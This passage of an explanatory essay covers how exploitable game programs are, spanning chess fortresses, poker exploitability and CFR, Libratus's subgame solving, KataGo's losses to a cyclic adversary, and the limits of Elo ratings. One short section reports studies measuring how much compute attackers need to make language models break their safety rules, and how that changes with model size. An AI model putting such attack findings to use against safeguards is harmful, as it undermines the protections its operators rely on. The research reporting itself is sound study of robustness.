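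However, Leela uses much the same kind of search as KataGo. If Stockfish's type of search protects it, Leela should be easier to exploit. Nobody seems to have tested this by training an adversary against Leela.

Chess programmers also test their engines on large collections of difficult positions, and some write special code to handle them. Crystal, a version of Stockfish that can detect some fortresses, solved 54% of the fortress set at two minutes a move, compared with Stockfish's 42%. At twenty minutes the two were almost level, at 58% and 57%. Hand-built tests and fixes have helped, but many fortress errors remain. Developers also rely heavily on matches between versions. Stockfish's developers, for example, reported that version 17.1 gained up to 20 rating points over the previous version. Such a match wouldn't reveal a weakness that both versions share and neither can provoke.

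The remaining explanation is that nobody has tried hard enough to find an exploit. No published attack on a top chess engine appears to have used nearly as much compute as went into the cyclic adversary. KataGo's weakness also went unnoticed for years, so the lack of a known exploit in chess is only modest evidence that none exists. It is somewhat stronger evidence than it was in Go, because strong chess players spent decades looking for ways to beat engines and had less and less success.

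An attack on Leela would be the most useful test. Its network and search are similar enough to KataGo's that researchers could reuse much of the method, although they would have to decide how much to reward the adversary for a draw. If an adversary trained as much as the one that beat KataGo failed against Leela, that would be good evidence that something about chess makes engines harder to exploit.

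## What do poker programs show, where exploitability can be measured?

Researchers can calculate a program's exploitability exactly in some forms of poker, but in Go and chess they can only put a lower bound on it for strong programs. Because poker is scored in chips, a slight weakness shows up as a slight loss.

### How often to bluff

A perfect chess player can play the same best move whenever a position comes up. A poker player who always acts the same way with the same cards helps opponents work out what they are, so good poker players vary their actions at random.

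Suppose the pot holds 1 chip and one player, the bettor, knows whether they have the winning hand, which they do half the time. The bettor can bet 1 chip or show the cards without betting. After a bet, the other player can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. A call wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 chip otherwise. If a fraction x of the bets are bluffs, a call gains on average

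2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1

When a player bets one chip into a one-chip pot and one bet in three is a bluff, the caller does equally well by calling or folding. If half the bets are bluffs, each call gains 0.5 chips on average.

The bettor can bluff at the right rate by betting all the winning hands and half the losing ones. This earns 0.75 chips a hand on average whatever the caller does, and a caller who calls half the bets can hold the bettor to that amount. A bettor who bluffs with every losing hand averages only 0.5 against someone who always calls, and one who never bluffs averages the same against someone who always folds. Both have an exploitability of 0.25 chips a hand, but the best responses to them are opposites. The constant bluffer still earns a full chip a hand from someone who always folds.

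### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Real poker has far too many situations to balance by hand. Most of the programs in this section use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that works by playing against itself repeatedly. A decision point here means a situation as the player sees it: their own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far, but not the opponent's cards.

1. At every decision point, the program starts by giving each action the same probability.
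2. It simulates a hand and works out what each available action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy.
3. For each action, it subtracts what its current mixture of actions earned on average. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, called the regret.
4. The next time it reaches that decision point, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets.
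5. It repeats this many times and finally plays the average of all the strategies it has used.

For example, suppose a program folds, calls and raises with equal probability, and these actions would have earned 0, 3 and −6 chips. The mixture earned −1 on average, so the regrets are 1, 4 and −5. Next time, the program folds with probability 1/5, calls with probability 4/5 and does not raise.

The algorithm is called "counterfactual" because it weights these differences by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to the decision point if the player were trying to get there. Unlike KataGo, the program therefore keeps learning about situations that its own strategy avoids.

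As the number of simulated hands grows, the average regret per hand shrinks towards zero, which means that no fixed alternative would have done noticeably better against the opponent's average play. When that holds for both players, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't cover the latest strategy, which may keep switching from one reply to another.

### Limit hold'em

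In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and the players share five more that appear over four rounds of betting. The two-player game is called heads-up, and in its limit version the rules fix the size of each bet. Researchers measure results in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), where a game is a single hand. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two compulsory opening bets. A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/g, because they lose the big blind in one hand and half of it in the next. Professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent.

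For years, researchers could compare these programs only in tournaments. Finding a best response seemed to require a pass through all 9.17 × 10^17 states of the game, which would take about ten years at three billion states a second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method, which works through the possible sequences of bets and shared cards and evaluates all the private hands together at each point. With some other savings, this reduced the calculation to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72 processors.

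They used the method on seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mbb/g. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, had an exploitability of 300. The least exploitable program, Hyperborean, lost to it by about 3 mbb/g. PULPO, with an exploitability of 399, lost to Rockhopper by only 9. It also won the competition's other event, which rewarded winning as much as possible from the whole field. The margins between programs were tiny compared with the losses a best response could inflict.

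Four years later, the program Cepheus came very close to playing limit hold'em perfectly, with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of their 2015 report, describes how they ran CFR+, a variant of CFR, on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero, so an action that has done badly in the past can return as soon as it proves useful. It also updates the whole game on every pass, rather than a sample of it.

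Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime isn't long enough to detect an error this small. They imagine someone playing the best response for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, or about 61 million hands. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. To be 95% sure that the winnings weren't luck, the player's average gain per hand would have to exceed roughly

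1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or about 1 mbb/g. Cepheus loses slightly less than that.

They also played Cepheus against older programs. The table gives results in mbb/g.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
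| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals in 2008. It switched between five strategies, and Johanson and colleagues found that each had an exploitability between 227 and 264 mbb/g, several times what a professional hopes to win from a weak player. So beating professionals doesn't establish that a program is hard to exploit. Doing well against a nearly perfect opponent doesn't establish it either. Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did but was far more exploitable, because Cepheus, like the optimal player in rock-paper-scissors, misses most of what a best response would win.

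The strong form of the ideal-agent model therefore works almost exactly for Cepheus. We can forecast that no opponent will win more than about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it in the long run. Achieving this required an algorithm designed to approach equilibrium and a game small enough for a computer to store a strategy for every decision point. The computation needed 10.9 terabytes of disk space even with compression.

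### When a finer model makes a program worse

Programs before Cepheus solved a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction, which treats similar hands as identical or allows only a few bet sizes. Developers assumed that a finer abstraction, closer to the real game, would give a less exploitable strategy.

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that a more detailed model of a game can produce a more exploitable strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a game with two kings, two queens and two jacks, in which each player has one private card and the players share another. The game is small enough to calculate any strategy's exploitability. In one simplified model, neither player could tell a jack from a queen before the shared card appeared, and the solution had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both players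 could tell all three ranks apart, it was 360. Adding bet sizes could have the same effect. In a no-limit version, a program's exploitability was 238 when its model contained only all-in bets and 373 when the model also contained pot-sized bets.

A simple game from the same paper shows how this happens. The first player chooses A or B, and the second player chooses a move at the same time. The table gives the first player's winnings.

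| | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c | Reply d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the model contains only action B and reply c. The solution is B, which wins at least 5 in the real game whatever the second player does. If we add A to the model, the solution changes to A, because A wins 8 against c and B wins only 5. A exploits a second player who can only reply with c, but in the real game the second player can answer A with d, and the first player then wins nothing.

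Waugh and colleagues prove that refining the player's own side of the model never increases exploitability if the model gives the opponent all the information and actions of the real game. In Leduc hold'em, a program that couldn't distinguish any of its private cards had an exploitability of 219 against a fully modelled opponent. Telling kings apart from the rest reduced this to 69, and telling all three ranks apart reduced it to 55. A program with complete information about its own side had an exploitability of 491 when its model gave the opponent a coarser view of the cards. In large games, though, modelling even one side in full usually takes too much computation.

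Johanson and colleagues looked for the same problem in limit hold'em and found that it seemed uncommon. Finer groups led to lower exploitability with all four methods of grouping hands that they tested. They did find a form of overfitting. As CFR kept improving a strategy within the abstraction, the strategy's exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose.

CFR-BR avoids part of this problem by searching within an abstraction for the strategy that is least exploitable in the real game. Using the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, it reduced exploitability from Hyperborean's 106 mbb/g to 37. The two programs' results against Cepheus were too close to tell apart, so a developer who relied on those matches would have missed the improvement.

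### Large losses in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The heads-up game has about 10^161 decision points, too many to calculate an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a method called local best response, which needs much less computation.

The method tracks the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each pair's probability by the chance that the program would have taken that action with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It chooses its own most profitable action by assuming that the program will either fold at once or play on with no further bets from either player. This assumption is often wrong, but the method still plays legal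 poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested two older versions of Hyperborean and the programs that came second and third in the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. They didn't test the winner because its developers couldn't take part in time. All four programs lost more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times as much as a player who always folds. In the 2016 competition, less than 24 mbb/g separated the top three in their matches with each other. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but was less exploitable in this test.

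Most of the loss seems to come from grouping hands together. Against Hyperborean 2014, the attacker won about 4,800 mbb/g using only bet sizes in that program's model, and other sizes didn't help. Bet sizes also matter. One program in the study distinguished every hand, but its model included only two bets, a pot-sized bet and all-in. The attacker lost 536 mbb/g to it when restricted to those bets and won 2,403 mbb/g when allowed 56 bet sizes.

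The result also depended heavily on when the attacker could start betting. It won 4,675 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014 when it had to wait until the third round, but only 574 when it could bet from the first, because it bet too much before it had learned enough about the opponent's hand. Someone who had tried only the version that could bet from the first round might have thought the program was much harder to exploit than it was.

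The attacker could check how the program would act with every possible hand, which no human opponent can do. A human would have to find a pattern in the program's errors from the hands they had seen. Johanson and colleagues similarly think that in limit hold'em, an opponent who doesn't know a program's whole strategy in advance is unlikely to win the full amount that its exploitability measures. A large exploitability therefore doesn't by itself undermine the weak form of the ideal-agent model.

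### How Libratus handled unexpected bets

Bet sizes do offer such a pattern. Programs used to round an unfamiliar bet to the nearest size in their model. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of treating a $150 bet as $200.

To see why this is dangerous, take a pot of $100 in the simple betting game above. Against a $200 bet, the caller should call a third of the time, which makes a bluff break even. Against a $150 bet, the caller should call 40% of the time. A program that rounds $150 up to $200 folds too often, so each $150 bluff gains on average

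2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $150 ≈ $16.67

An opponent who notices this can repeat it for as long as the program keeps rounding the same way.

Libratus (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) faced opponents who would look for such weaknesses. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em over 20 days and 120,000 hands, with $200,000 in prize money. Before the match, it used a form of CFR to solve an abstraction of the game, which produced a complete but approximate strategy called the blueprint.

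Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. From the third betting round, or sooner if the rest of the game was small enough, it worked out a more detailed strategy during play. It no longer grouped hands, and if the opponent made a bet that wasn't in its model, it added that exact bet and solved the rest of the hand again.

A chess program can work out the rest of a game without considering how it reached the position, but a poker program can't. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a coin toss that only the first player sees. The first player can either sell the coin or play on. Selling earns $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side, and the first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

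If the second player always guesses heads, the first player sells when the coin lands heads and plays on when it lands tails, for an average gain of $0.75. The second player's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest, which holds the first player's average gain to zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, the second player should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the guessing game is the same. The right strategy for the guess depends on what the first player could have earned by selling.

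Libratus took account of this by adding an imaginary choice at the start of each part of the game that it solved. For each possible hand, the opponent could either play on or take a payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of the hand's value. If a new strategy was too generous to some hands, this would show up because an opponent holding them would play on. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimates are off by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only those parts of the game. The proof doesn't limit the errors in the rest of the blueprint, so it doesn't show how exploitable Libratus was overall.

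The blueprint still had gaps early in the hand, and Libratus repaired some of them between playing days. It couldn't calculate a reply to every possible bet, so it used the bets its opponents had made to decide which replies to add to the blueprint. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes this as Libratus correcting its own strategy to get closer to equilibrium, rather than exploiting the professionals' mistakes.

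This is a limited version of the self-correction that Arbital's argument for efficiency relies on. The professionals' search for weaknesses also revealed what Libratus needed to repair. But Libratus could repair only gaps that someone had tried to use, and four people playing for 20 days can't have tried more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Recent measurements

Exact measurements still come from small games or small parts of large ones. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes exploitability as exactly computable for Leduc poker and for Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) uses a language model to help decide which hands a program should treat alike, and tests this on two no-limit endgames. With 100 groups of hands, the resulting strategies were about 62% less exploitable than those from a standard grouping by hand strength, but with 20 groups they were 28% more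 exploitable on average.

The available evidence for a current engine playing the whole no-limit game is a match result. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that their company's engine, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g). This was a later version of Slumbot than the one Lisý and Bowling tested, and it had won the 2018 competition. The margin is large by professional standards and is good evidence that GTO Wizard AI is stronger than Slumbot in a direct match. But the engine could win by that much and still lose thousands of mbb/g to a best response, as the 2016 programs did to a fairly crude attacker.

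## Does a stronger program become harder to exploit?

GTO Wizard AI's win over Slumbot showed that it was the stronger program, but not how exploitable it was. A developer might hope that each stronger version of a program also loses less to the opponent best able to exploit it.

### Average results and worst results

A program's average-case strength depends on which opponents we count. Its exploitability depends only on the opponent that does best against it. Suppose two versions of a Go program have these chances of winning:

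| | Amateur | Professional | Rival program | Prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| New version | 100% | 90% | 80% | 3% |

If the games are split equally among amateurs, professionals and rival programs, the old version wins 60% and the new one 90%. The new version is much stronger, but both lose 97% of their games against the attacker, so each has an exploitability of at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

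Even if the attacker sometimes played, it would barely change the average win rate. If it played in one game out of a hundred and always won, the new version's win rate would drop from 90% to 89.1%.

A program that often loses to ordinary opponents will do at least as badly in the worst case, because its worst result can't be better than its average. But a program that usually beats ordinary opponents can still do badly in the worst case, as KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary show.

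### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

The attacker in the table is only the most effective one that anyone has tried. If an adversary wins 97% of its games, the best response wins at least 97%, apart from sampling error. To prove that the best response wins no more than that, researchers would have to show that no other strategy does better, which they have done in limit hold'em but not in Go.

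The true figure can be much higher than the bound. Timbers and colleagues tested their learned attacker on games where the exact best response is known, and in most cases it achieved at least 95% of the possible gain. But against a limit hold'em player that acts at random, it achieved only about 90%, and the older local best response method about 65%.

Their attacker also won 1,259 mbb/g from a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot. Local best response had already won about 4,000 mbb/g from the original, when it could not start its attack until the third betting round. Unless the reconstruction was much less exploitable than the original, the learned attacker won less than a third of what it could have.

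This makes it hard to compare two programs. If the same attack wins 90% of its games against an old version and 60% against a new one, the new version may be less exploitable. It may also have a different weakness that the attack doesn't exploit.

### The cost of finding the exploit

Two programs can be equally exploitable and still differ in how hard it is to find the exploit. Timbers and colleagues give an example from Leduc hold'em. A player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy that CFR+ produced after only seven passes through the game has one of 1.01. The learned attacker needed more training to exploit the CFR+ strategy, because beating a player who always folds takes almost no skill.

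The effort an attack takes is therefore worth measuring separately. Tseng and colleagues' three tests of robustness cover different parts of the problem, and a program's general strength affects each differently. The defended versions of KataGo mostly failed these tests.

Greater general strength helps a program pass the human test only if it removes the blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. A program that plays 200 brilliant moves and then falls into a novice's trap still fails. The test is harder if the standard is a professional or a world champion instead.

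Researchers can measure the compute needed to train a successful attacker in GPU-days or as a fraction of the compute used to train the program, and one measure can rise while the other falls. KataGo's May 2024 network took almost twice as much compute to train as its June 2022 network, and the best published attack on the newer network took about 65% more total training compute than the original attack. Attacking the newer network therefore took more GPU-days but a slightly smaller fraction of the network's own training compute, about 9% instead of 10%. The comparison is rough because the newer attack won less often and the newer network had also trained on ring positions.

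The thinking-time test is the most useful for finding out how much robustness a given amount of strength adds, because it measures the rate at which a program's results improve as it searches more.

### Stronger networks

Better training removes crude weaknesses. Wang and colleagues also tried their hand-written attackers on an older, weaker KataGo network. Without search, it lost every game to both the attacker that played random moves around the edge of the board and the one that played random moves everywhere. The June 2022 network did much better against both. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to remove the easy exploits, so those that remain should be harder to find.

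But they also trained one adversary against each network and then had each adversary play the other network. Each did better against the network it had trained against, even when the other network was weaker. If general strength were the main protection, both adversaries should have found the older network easier to beat. Further training seems to have replaced some weaknesses with others.

Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero. In one, the value head learned to predict the final result of the game, and in the other, it learned to predict its own estimate 25 moves later. The second version won about 77% of the games between them. Yet after the same kind of training, an attacker won about 40% of its games against this stronger version and only about 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them by playing a match would have picked the one that was easier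 to attack.

Neither result shows that the programs were exploitable, because a copy of either program would have won half its games against the original. The results show only how well one attacker did. Timbers and colleagues then gave the attacker a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with a single search step and increasing the search in stages to 800. According to Wang and colleagues, after this training the attacker won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The earlier figures had been low partly because the attacker hadn't trained well enough. The weaker version may therefore have been just as exploitable as the stronger one, but with a weakness that was harder to learn.

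### Larger language models

Recent studies of language models have also found that size helps unevenly. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured attackers' success per unit of computation when they tried to make a model break its safety rules. Between models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the network), this fell by a factor of 19.7 for an attack that needs a lot of computation, but only by 2.6 for one that needs little. The gains also tend to shrink as models grow. *FLUKE* (2025) measured how unreliable models became when the wording of maths problems changed. For spelling changes, unreliability fell from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 2% at 70 billion, and was still 2% at 405 billion. For changes involving negation, it was 22%, 17% and 18% at the same three sizes. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026)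 found that unusually encoded text did less damage to larger models, with most of the improvement between 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The trend isn't consistent, though. Among the 21 models in *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), those with more capacity generally tolerated more false examples in their prompts, although a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outdid one with 7 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a model that scores other models' answers, and the middle one was generally the hardest to mislead. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that document-search models' resistance to attack improved smoothly with size only after adversarial training. These studies varied the size of the model, so they don't show whether longer reasoning before answering would help. The nearest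 equivalent in KataGo is more search, and researchers have measured its effect over a very wide range.

### More search

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against ordinary KataGo with increasing amounts of search. The adversary won 97.3% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move, 82% of 50 games at one million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million.

The adversary never trained against a victim using more than 131,072 visits, yet its method still worked against one using about 76 times as many. An attacker can therefore avoid most of the computation needed to train against a deep search by training against a shallower one and hoping that the exploit carries over.

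KataGo's odds of winning slightly more than doubled, on average, for each tenfold increase in search. At 4,096 visits, it won about 27 games for every 973 it lost. At ten million visits, it won 28 for every 72 it lost, so about 2,400 times as much search made its odds about 14 times as good.

More search improves KataGo's results much faster against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of KataGo's visits adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating. A 400-point lead in Elo means ten-to-one odds of winning. They estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points to an older KataGo network's rating. At that rate, ten times as much search multiplies KataGo's odds of beating a fixed ordinary opponent by about 17.

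The table applies the same calculation to the later attacks, using win rates from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Victim's odds multiplied by, per tenfold search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 network | Original cyclic | 4,096 to 10 million | 97% to 72% | 2.2 |
| May 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 to 100,000 | 47% to 17.5% | 2.8 |
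| December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 to 65,536 | 65% to 27% | 3.8 |
| May 2024 network | Large ring | 4,096 to 65,536 | 75% to 56% | 2.0 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 to 65,536 | 59% to 42% | 1.8 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Atari | 512 to 4,096 | 81% to 4% | over 100 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Opening passes | 512 to 4,096 | 91% to 5% | over 100 |

These rates are approximate. The adversary played only 50 games at ten million visits, so its true win rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 84%, which would put the first multiplier between about 1.8 and 2.6. KataGo also ran that test with 1,024 search threads, which makes it play somewhat worse than it would with the same number of visits on a single thread. But even the highest figure for the five strongest cyclic attacks is far below 17. Tseng and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion, since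 the defended programs needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves.

Search helps much more against the atari and passing attacks than against an ordinary opponent. In the atari attack, this is probably because the capture follows the losing move soon enough for a moderately deep search to reach it. In the other cyclic attacks, the ring may be impossible to save long before it is captured, so more search mostly adds wrong estimates to the average.

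Even a very large search doesn't always find the correct move. The game analysis page of the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five games that KataGo lost while using a million visits a move. The researchers took a position from each game and let KataGo search it with a billion visits, and it still didn't find the correct move. They chose these games because the search failed, so the games don't show how often a billion visits would be enough.

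If the June 2022 network kept improving with search at the same rate, KataGo would need about 160 million visits a move to win half its games against the original adversary. Ten million visits already take over an hour, so each move would take most of a day. Limiting the adversary to winning 1% of games would take roughly 100 trillion visits, or more than a thousand years a move. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far, and these estimates assume that the attacker doesn't train any further. Extra strength protects KataGo well against crude tricks and against traps that work within a few moves, but against the ring attacks, ten times the search only improves its odds by a factor of about two to four.

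## What does a single rating leave out?

Programmers usually compare game programs by Elo ratings. Each player gets one number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives their chances against each other. This works well for most pairs of players, but no three numbers can fit the results of games among KataGo, the cyclic adversary and an amateur.

### How Elo ratings work

If players i and j have ratings r(i) and r(j), the formula predicts that i wins with probability

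P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400))

Equal ratings give each player a 50% chance. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

After each game, the system corrects the ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains about 3 points by winning and loses about 29 by losing. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins matches the actual total. Very different results can produce the same totals, and therefore the same ratings.

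The formula assumes that rating gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, A must be 400 above C, so odds of about 3.2 to 1 in the first two pairings imply odds of 10 to 1 in the third. This lets researchers compare players who have never met. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength this way. They assumed that ELF OpenGo with a deep search would win at least 90% of its games against the world's best player, who was rated 3,845, and so gave it a rating of at least 4,245. They then added and subtracted the gaps between that program and several others, which put KataGo at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional, and at 4,500 with 512 search steps a move. They acknowledge that the calculation depends critically on ratings adding up among very strong players.

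Rating gaps can fail to add up even when the players have a clear order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of such cases. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best player because it is favored against both opponents. But if all three play each other equally often, A wins 55% of its games and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher rating and the formula wrongly predicts that B is favored against A. A program can therefore top a rating list by beating weak opponents almost every time, even if it loses slightly more often than it wins against its closest rival.

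### The Go triangle

The cyclic adversary beat KataGo in about 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Solving the formula for the rating gap gives

400 × log10(0.97 / 0.03) ≈ 604

so the adversary should be rated 604 points above KataGo. By Wang and colleagues' estimate, KataGo at this setting is above 4,500, which would put the adversary above 5,100 and give the best human less than one chance in a thousand against it. In fact, its rank on the KGS server was about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

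No choice of ratings fits all three results. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the adversary. Since the winner of each pairing needs the higher rating, the adversary's rating would have to be higher than itself.

A rating system would still rate all three players. If each beat the next 97% of the time, in a cycle, and they all played equally often, each would win half its games. They would get the same rating, and the formula would predict a 50% chance of winning in every game. If the adversary played only one kind of opponent, its rating would fit its results but depend on the opponent. Against people, it would get a novice's rating, as it did on KGS. Against KataGo, its rating would be 604 points above KataGo's.

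### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues split a table of results into a transitive part, which a single rating per player can describe, and a cyclic part, which it can't. They first convert each win rate into log-odds. The example below instead uses the rating lead that would produce each win rate, which is easier to compare with Elo.

Suppose the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time, which is a lead of about 600 points. To complete the example, suppose also that KataGo beats an amateur 99.9% of the time (a lead of 1,200) and that the amateur beats the adversary 85% of the time (a lead of 300). Each player's transitive rating is its average lead over all three players, counting its lead over itself as 0:

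- adversary: (600 − 300) / 3 = 100
- KataGo: (−600 + 1,200) / 3 = 200
- amateur: (300 − 1,200) / 3 = −300

The differences between these ratings are the transitive part. Subtracting them from the actual leads gives the cyclic part.

| Pairing | Actual lead | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary over KataGo | 600 | −100 | 700 |
| KataGo over amateur | 1,200 | 500 | 700 |
| Amateur over adversary | 300 | −400 | 700 |

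The transitive part alone predicts that KataGo beats the adversary 64% of the time and that the adversary beats the amateur 91% of the time. Both predictions are wrong about who wins. Elo ratings fitted to equal numbers of games would rank the adversary first instead of KataGo, because they depend on total wins rather than average leads, but that ranking also gets one pairing wrong.

Ratings can exactly reproduce a table of results only if the leads around every loop of three players add up to zero, but here they add up to 2,100.

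Cycles also occur among Go programs that nobody trained to exploit each other. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at published results for seven versions of AlphaGo (DeepMind's first strong Go program) and an older program called Zen. A version of AlphaGo with only a value network beat a version with only a policy network 70% of the time. The policy version won all its games against Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

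To handle such cases, Balduzzi and colleagues add more numbers to each player's rating. In the simplest version, called mElo, player i has a rating and two further numbers, x(i) and y(i). The predicted log-odds that i beats j are then

r(i) − r(j) + x(i)·y(j) − y(i)·x(j)

Together, the last two terms change sign when the players swap places, as they should, but they don't have to sum to zero around a loop of players, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. With these terms, the model predicted the right winner in all three AlphaGo and Zen pairings, and its predicted win rates were much closer to the real ones. Some of that improvement was guaranteed, since a model with three numbers per player can always fit the same results at least as well as a model with one.

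Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating. They give each player two numbers and predict the log-odds of a win from both players' numbers alone. If one of the two numbers is 1 for everyone, this reduces to Elo. They prove that any table of results is a sum of patterns, each produced by one pair of numbers per player, and that at most one of these patterns is transitive. The largest pattern therefore shows whether the results mainly form a ranking or a cycle.

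### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate players that doesn't depend on how many opponents of each kind are in the table. It uses an imaginary game in which two captains each secretly choose a player to send out, and the captain of the winning player scores that player's lead. If the table contains a cycle, a captain who always sends the same player is easy to counter, so the best plan is a mixture, which means choosing at random with the right probabilities. Each player's Nash average is its expected lead against this mixture. If several mixtures are equally good, the method uses the most evenly spread one.

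In the Go example, the mixture uses the adversary in four games out of seven, the amateur in two and KataGo in one. All three players have an average lead of zero against this mixture, so the method rates them as equals. KataGo appears least often because the adversary beats it heavily.

Nash averaging has an advantage over an ordinary average when someone adds a copy of a player. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Adding a second copy of C gives B two opponents it beats and A two it loses to, so an ordinary average ranks B first and A last. Nash averaging splits C's probability between the two copies and still rates everyone equally. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), adding copies can distort mElo too.

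Balduzzi and colleagues applied the same idea to 20 players' scores on 54 Atari video games, with one captain choosing the player and the other the game. Humans tied with the best programs, although programs had seemed to surpass them on these games. The researchers suggest that the usual set of games has too many that suit programs and too few that test specifically human skills.

Nash averaging has drawbacks. A tiny change in the results can move half of the mixture from one player to another. The method also measures worst-case performance, which may not suit someone who wants to know how a program will do against typical opponents. And it includes only the players in the table, so before the researchers trained the cyclic adversary, it would have put KataGo at or near the top, as Elo did.

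### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people enjoy have few cycles among very strong players. They picture a game's possible strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles at that level. In the middle, players have many styles that counter one another. Towards the top, styles matter less and the stronger player usually wins. The shape also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

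Go provably contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses hypothetical players who signal an identification number with their first stones, each staying on one half of the board to avoid captures. They then look up both numbers in a prearranged table, and the player listed as the loser loses on purpose. The table can specify any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. But such players are weak, so the proof doesn't show how many cycles there are among strong players.

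An optimal player can't belong to a cycle, because every member of a cycle loses to another member and nobody beats an optimal player on average. But this doesn't show how close to optimal a player must be before cycles become rare, and KataGo is almost as exploitable as a player can be.

The evidence for a narrow top therefore comes from experiments. For each of eight small board games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players, including some that tried to lose, by varying how far a standard search program looked ahead and the random choices it made. The ninth game was StarCraft II, a computer strategy game, for which they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

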